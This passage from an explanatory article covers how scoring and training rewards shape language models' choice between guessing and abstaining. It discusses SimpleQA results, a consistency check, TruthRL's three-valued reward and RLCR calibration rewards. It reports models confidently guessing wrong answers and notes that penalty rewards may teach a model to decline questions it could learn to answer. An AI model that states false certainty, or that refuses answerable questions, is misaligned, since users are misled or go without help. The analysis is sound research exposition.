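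The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. After this instruction, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions. Its correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Its earlier refusals were therefore well placed, since only about 9% of the answers it had withheld were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give.

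Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which Kalai and colleagues describe as awarding 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This makes guessing worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four leading models with and without a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from the accuracy and net scores the team reports.

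| Model | Without the check: right / wrong / declined | With the check: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check cut wrong answers by between a third and two-thirds, but it reduced accuracy for every model, so a developer who wanted a high place on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Once the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including 0. (At 0, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

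Claude Opus 4.5 declined most often by default. When told that only correct answers earn credit, it answered 46% of the questions correctly, up from 37%, so about a quarter of the answers it had withheld would have been right. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the four developers.

Stating a penalty made the models abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. They could follow an instruction to be cautious, but they could not accurately judge when their answers were at least 75% or 90% likely to be right.

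Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Their experiment shows that different scoring would favour a cautious model over a less cautious one, but it does not test another step in their argument, that developers would train more cautious models if benchmarks changed. New benchmarks also would not correct an SFT dataset full of confident answers to unfamiliar questions.

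### Rewarding abstention

RL can penalize wrong answers during training. SFT labels record what the base model knew before training, and they stay the same even if the model later learns or forgets the answers. In RL, the grader scores the model's current answers, so the feedback changes with the model's knowledge.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table compares this with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, using two invented groups of four answers. It shows how far each kind of answer scores above or below its group's average. (GRPO also rescales these differences, which does not affect their signs.)

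| Group | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "I don't know", three wrong | Binary | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| One "I don't know", three wrong | Three-valued | n/a | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Two right, one "I don't know", one wrong | Binary | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Two right, one "I don't know", one wrong | Three-valued | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The binary reward never favours abstaining because it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. If none of the model's attempts at a question is correct, the model learns nothing from them. If some are correct, the reward discourages abstentions as strongly as errors. In TruthRL's experiments, the binary reward quickly reduced abstentions to nearly zero, while the three-valued reward preserved a meaningful number of them. With the three-valued reward, the model also came to abstain less during training on questions where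 it had produced both a correct answer and an abstention.

Under the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. A penalty of 1 for wrong answers therefore rewards answering over abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. To raise that threshold to 90%, a developer would need a penalty of 9, and could expect many more abstentions.

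The reward may also teach a model to decline questions it could learn to answer. If the model recalls a fact in three of ten attempts, its wrong answers usually outnumber its right ones, so training tends to favour declining. More practice might have taught it to recall the fact reliably, as training on MaybeKnown facts did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The method also requires a model that sometimes abstains at the start, as in Kang and colleagues' RL runs.

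### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and state how confident it is, which leaves the decision to the user. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this with RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

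reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. That reward is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also has no reason to choose a bad answer that it can confidently call wrong.

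In the birthplace example, a model that answers "London" with a confidence of 100% has an expected reward of −0.20. If it gives the same answer with a confidence of 40%, its expected reward is 0.16. A reward for correctness alone would give 0.40 in both cases, so it would not discourage false certainty.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary RL made calibration worse, while RLCR substantially improved it and kept accuracy high, both on tasks like those in training and on different tasks. RLCR also gave better confidence estimates than separate classifiers trained to score finished answers.

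RLCR still rewards a model for giving a weak guess if it labels the guess as weak. That suits software that can discard answers below a chosen confidence, but it may not suit a reader who remembers the answer "London" and forgets that it came with 40% confidence. Precise confidence can also sound absurd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that claims to be "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday, where a person would say that they don't know.
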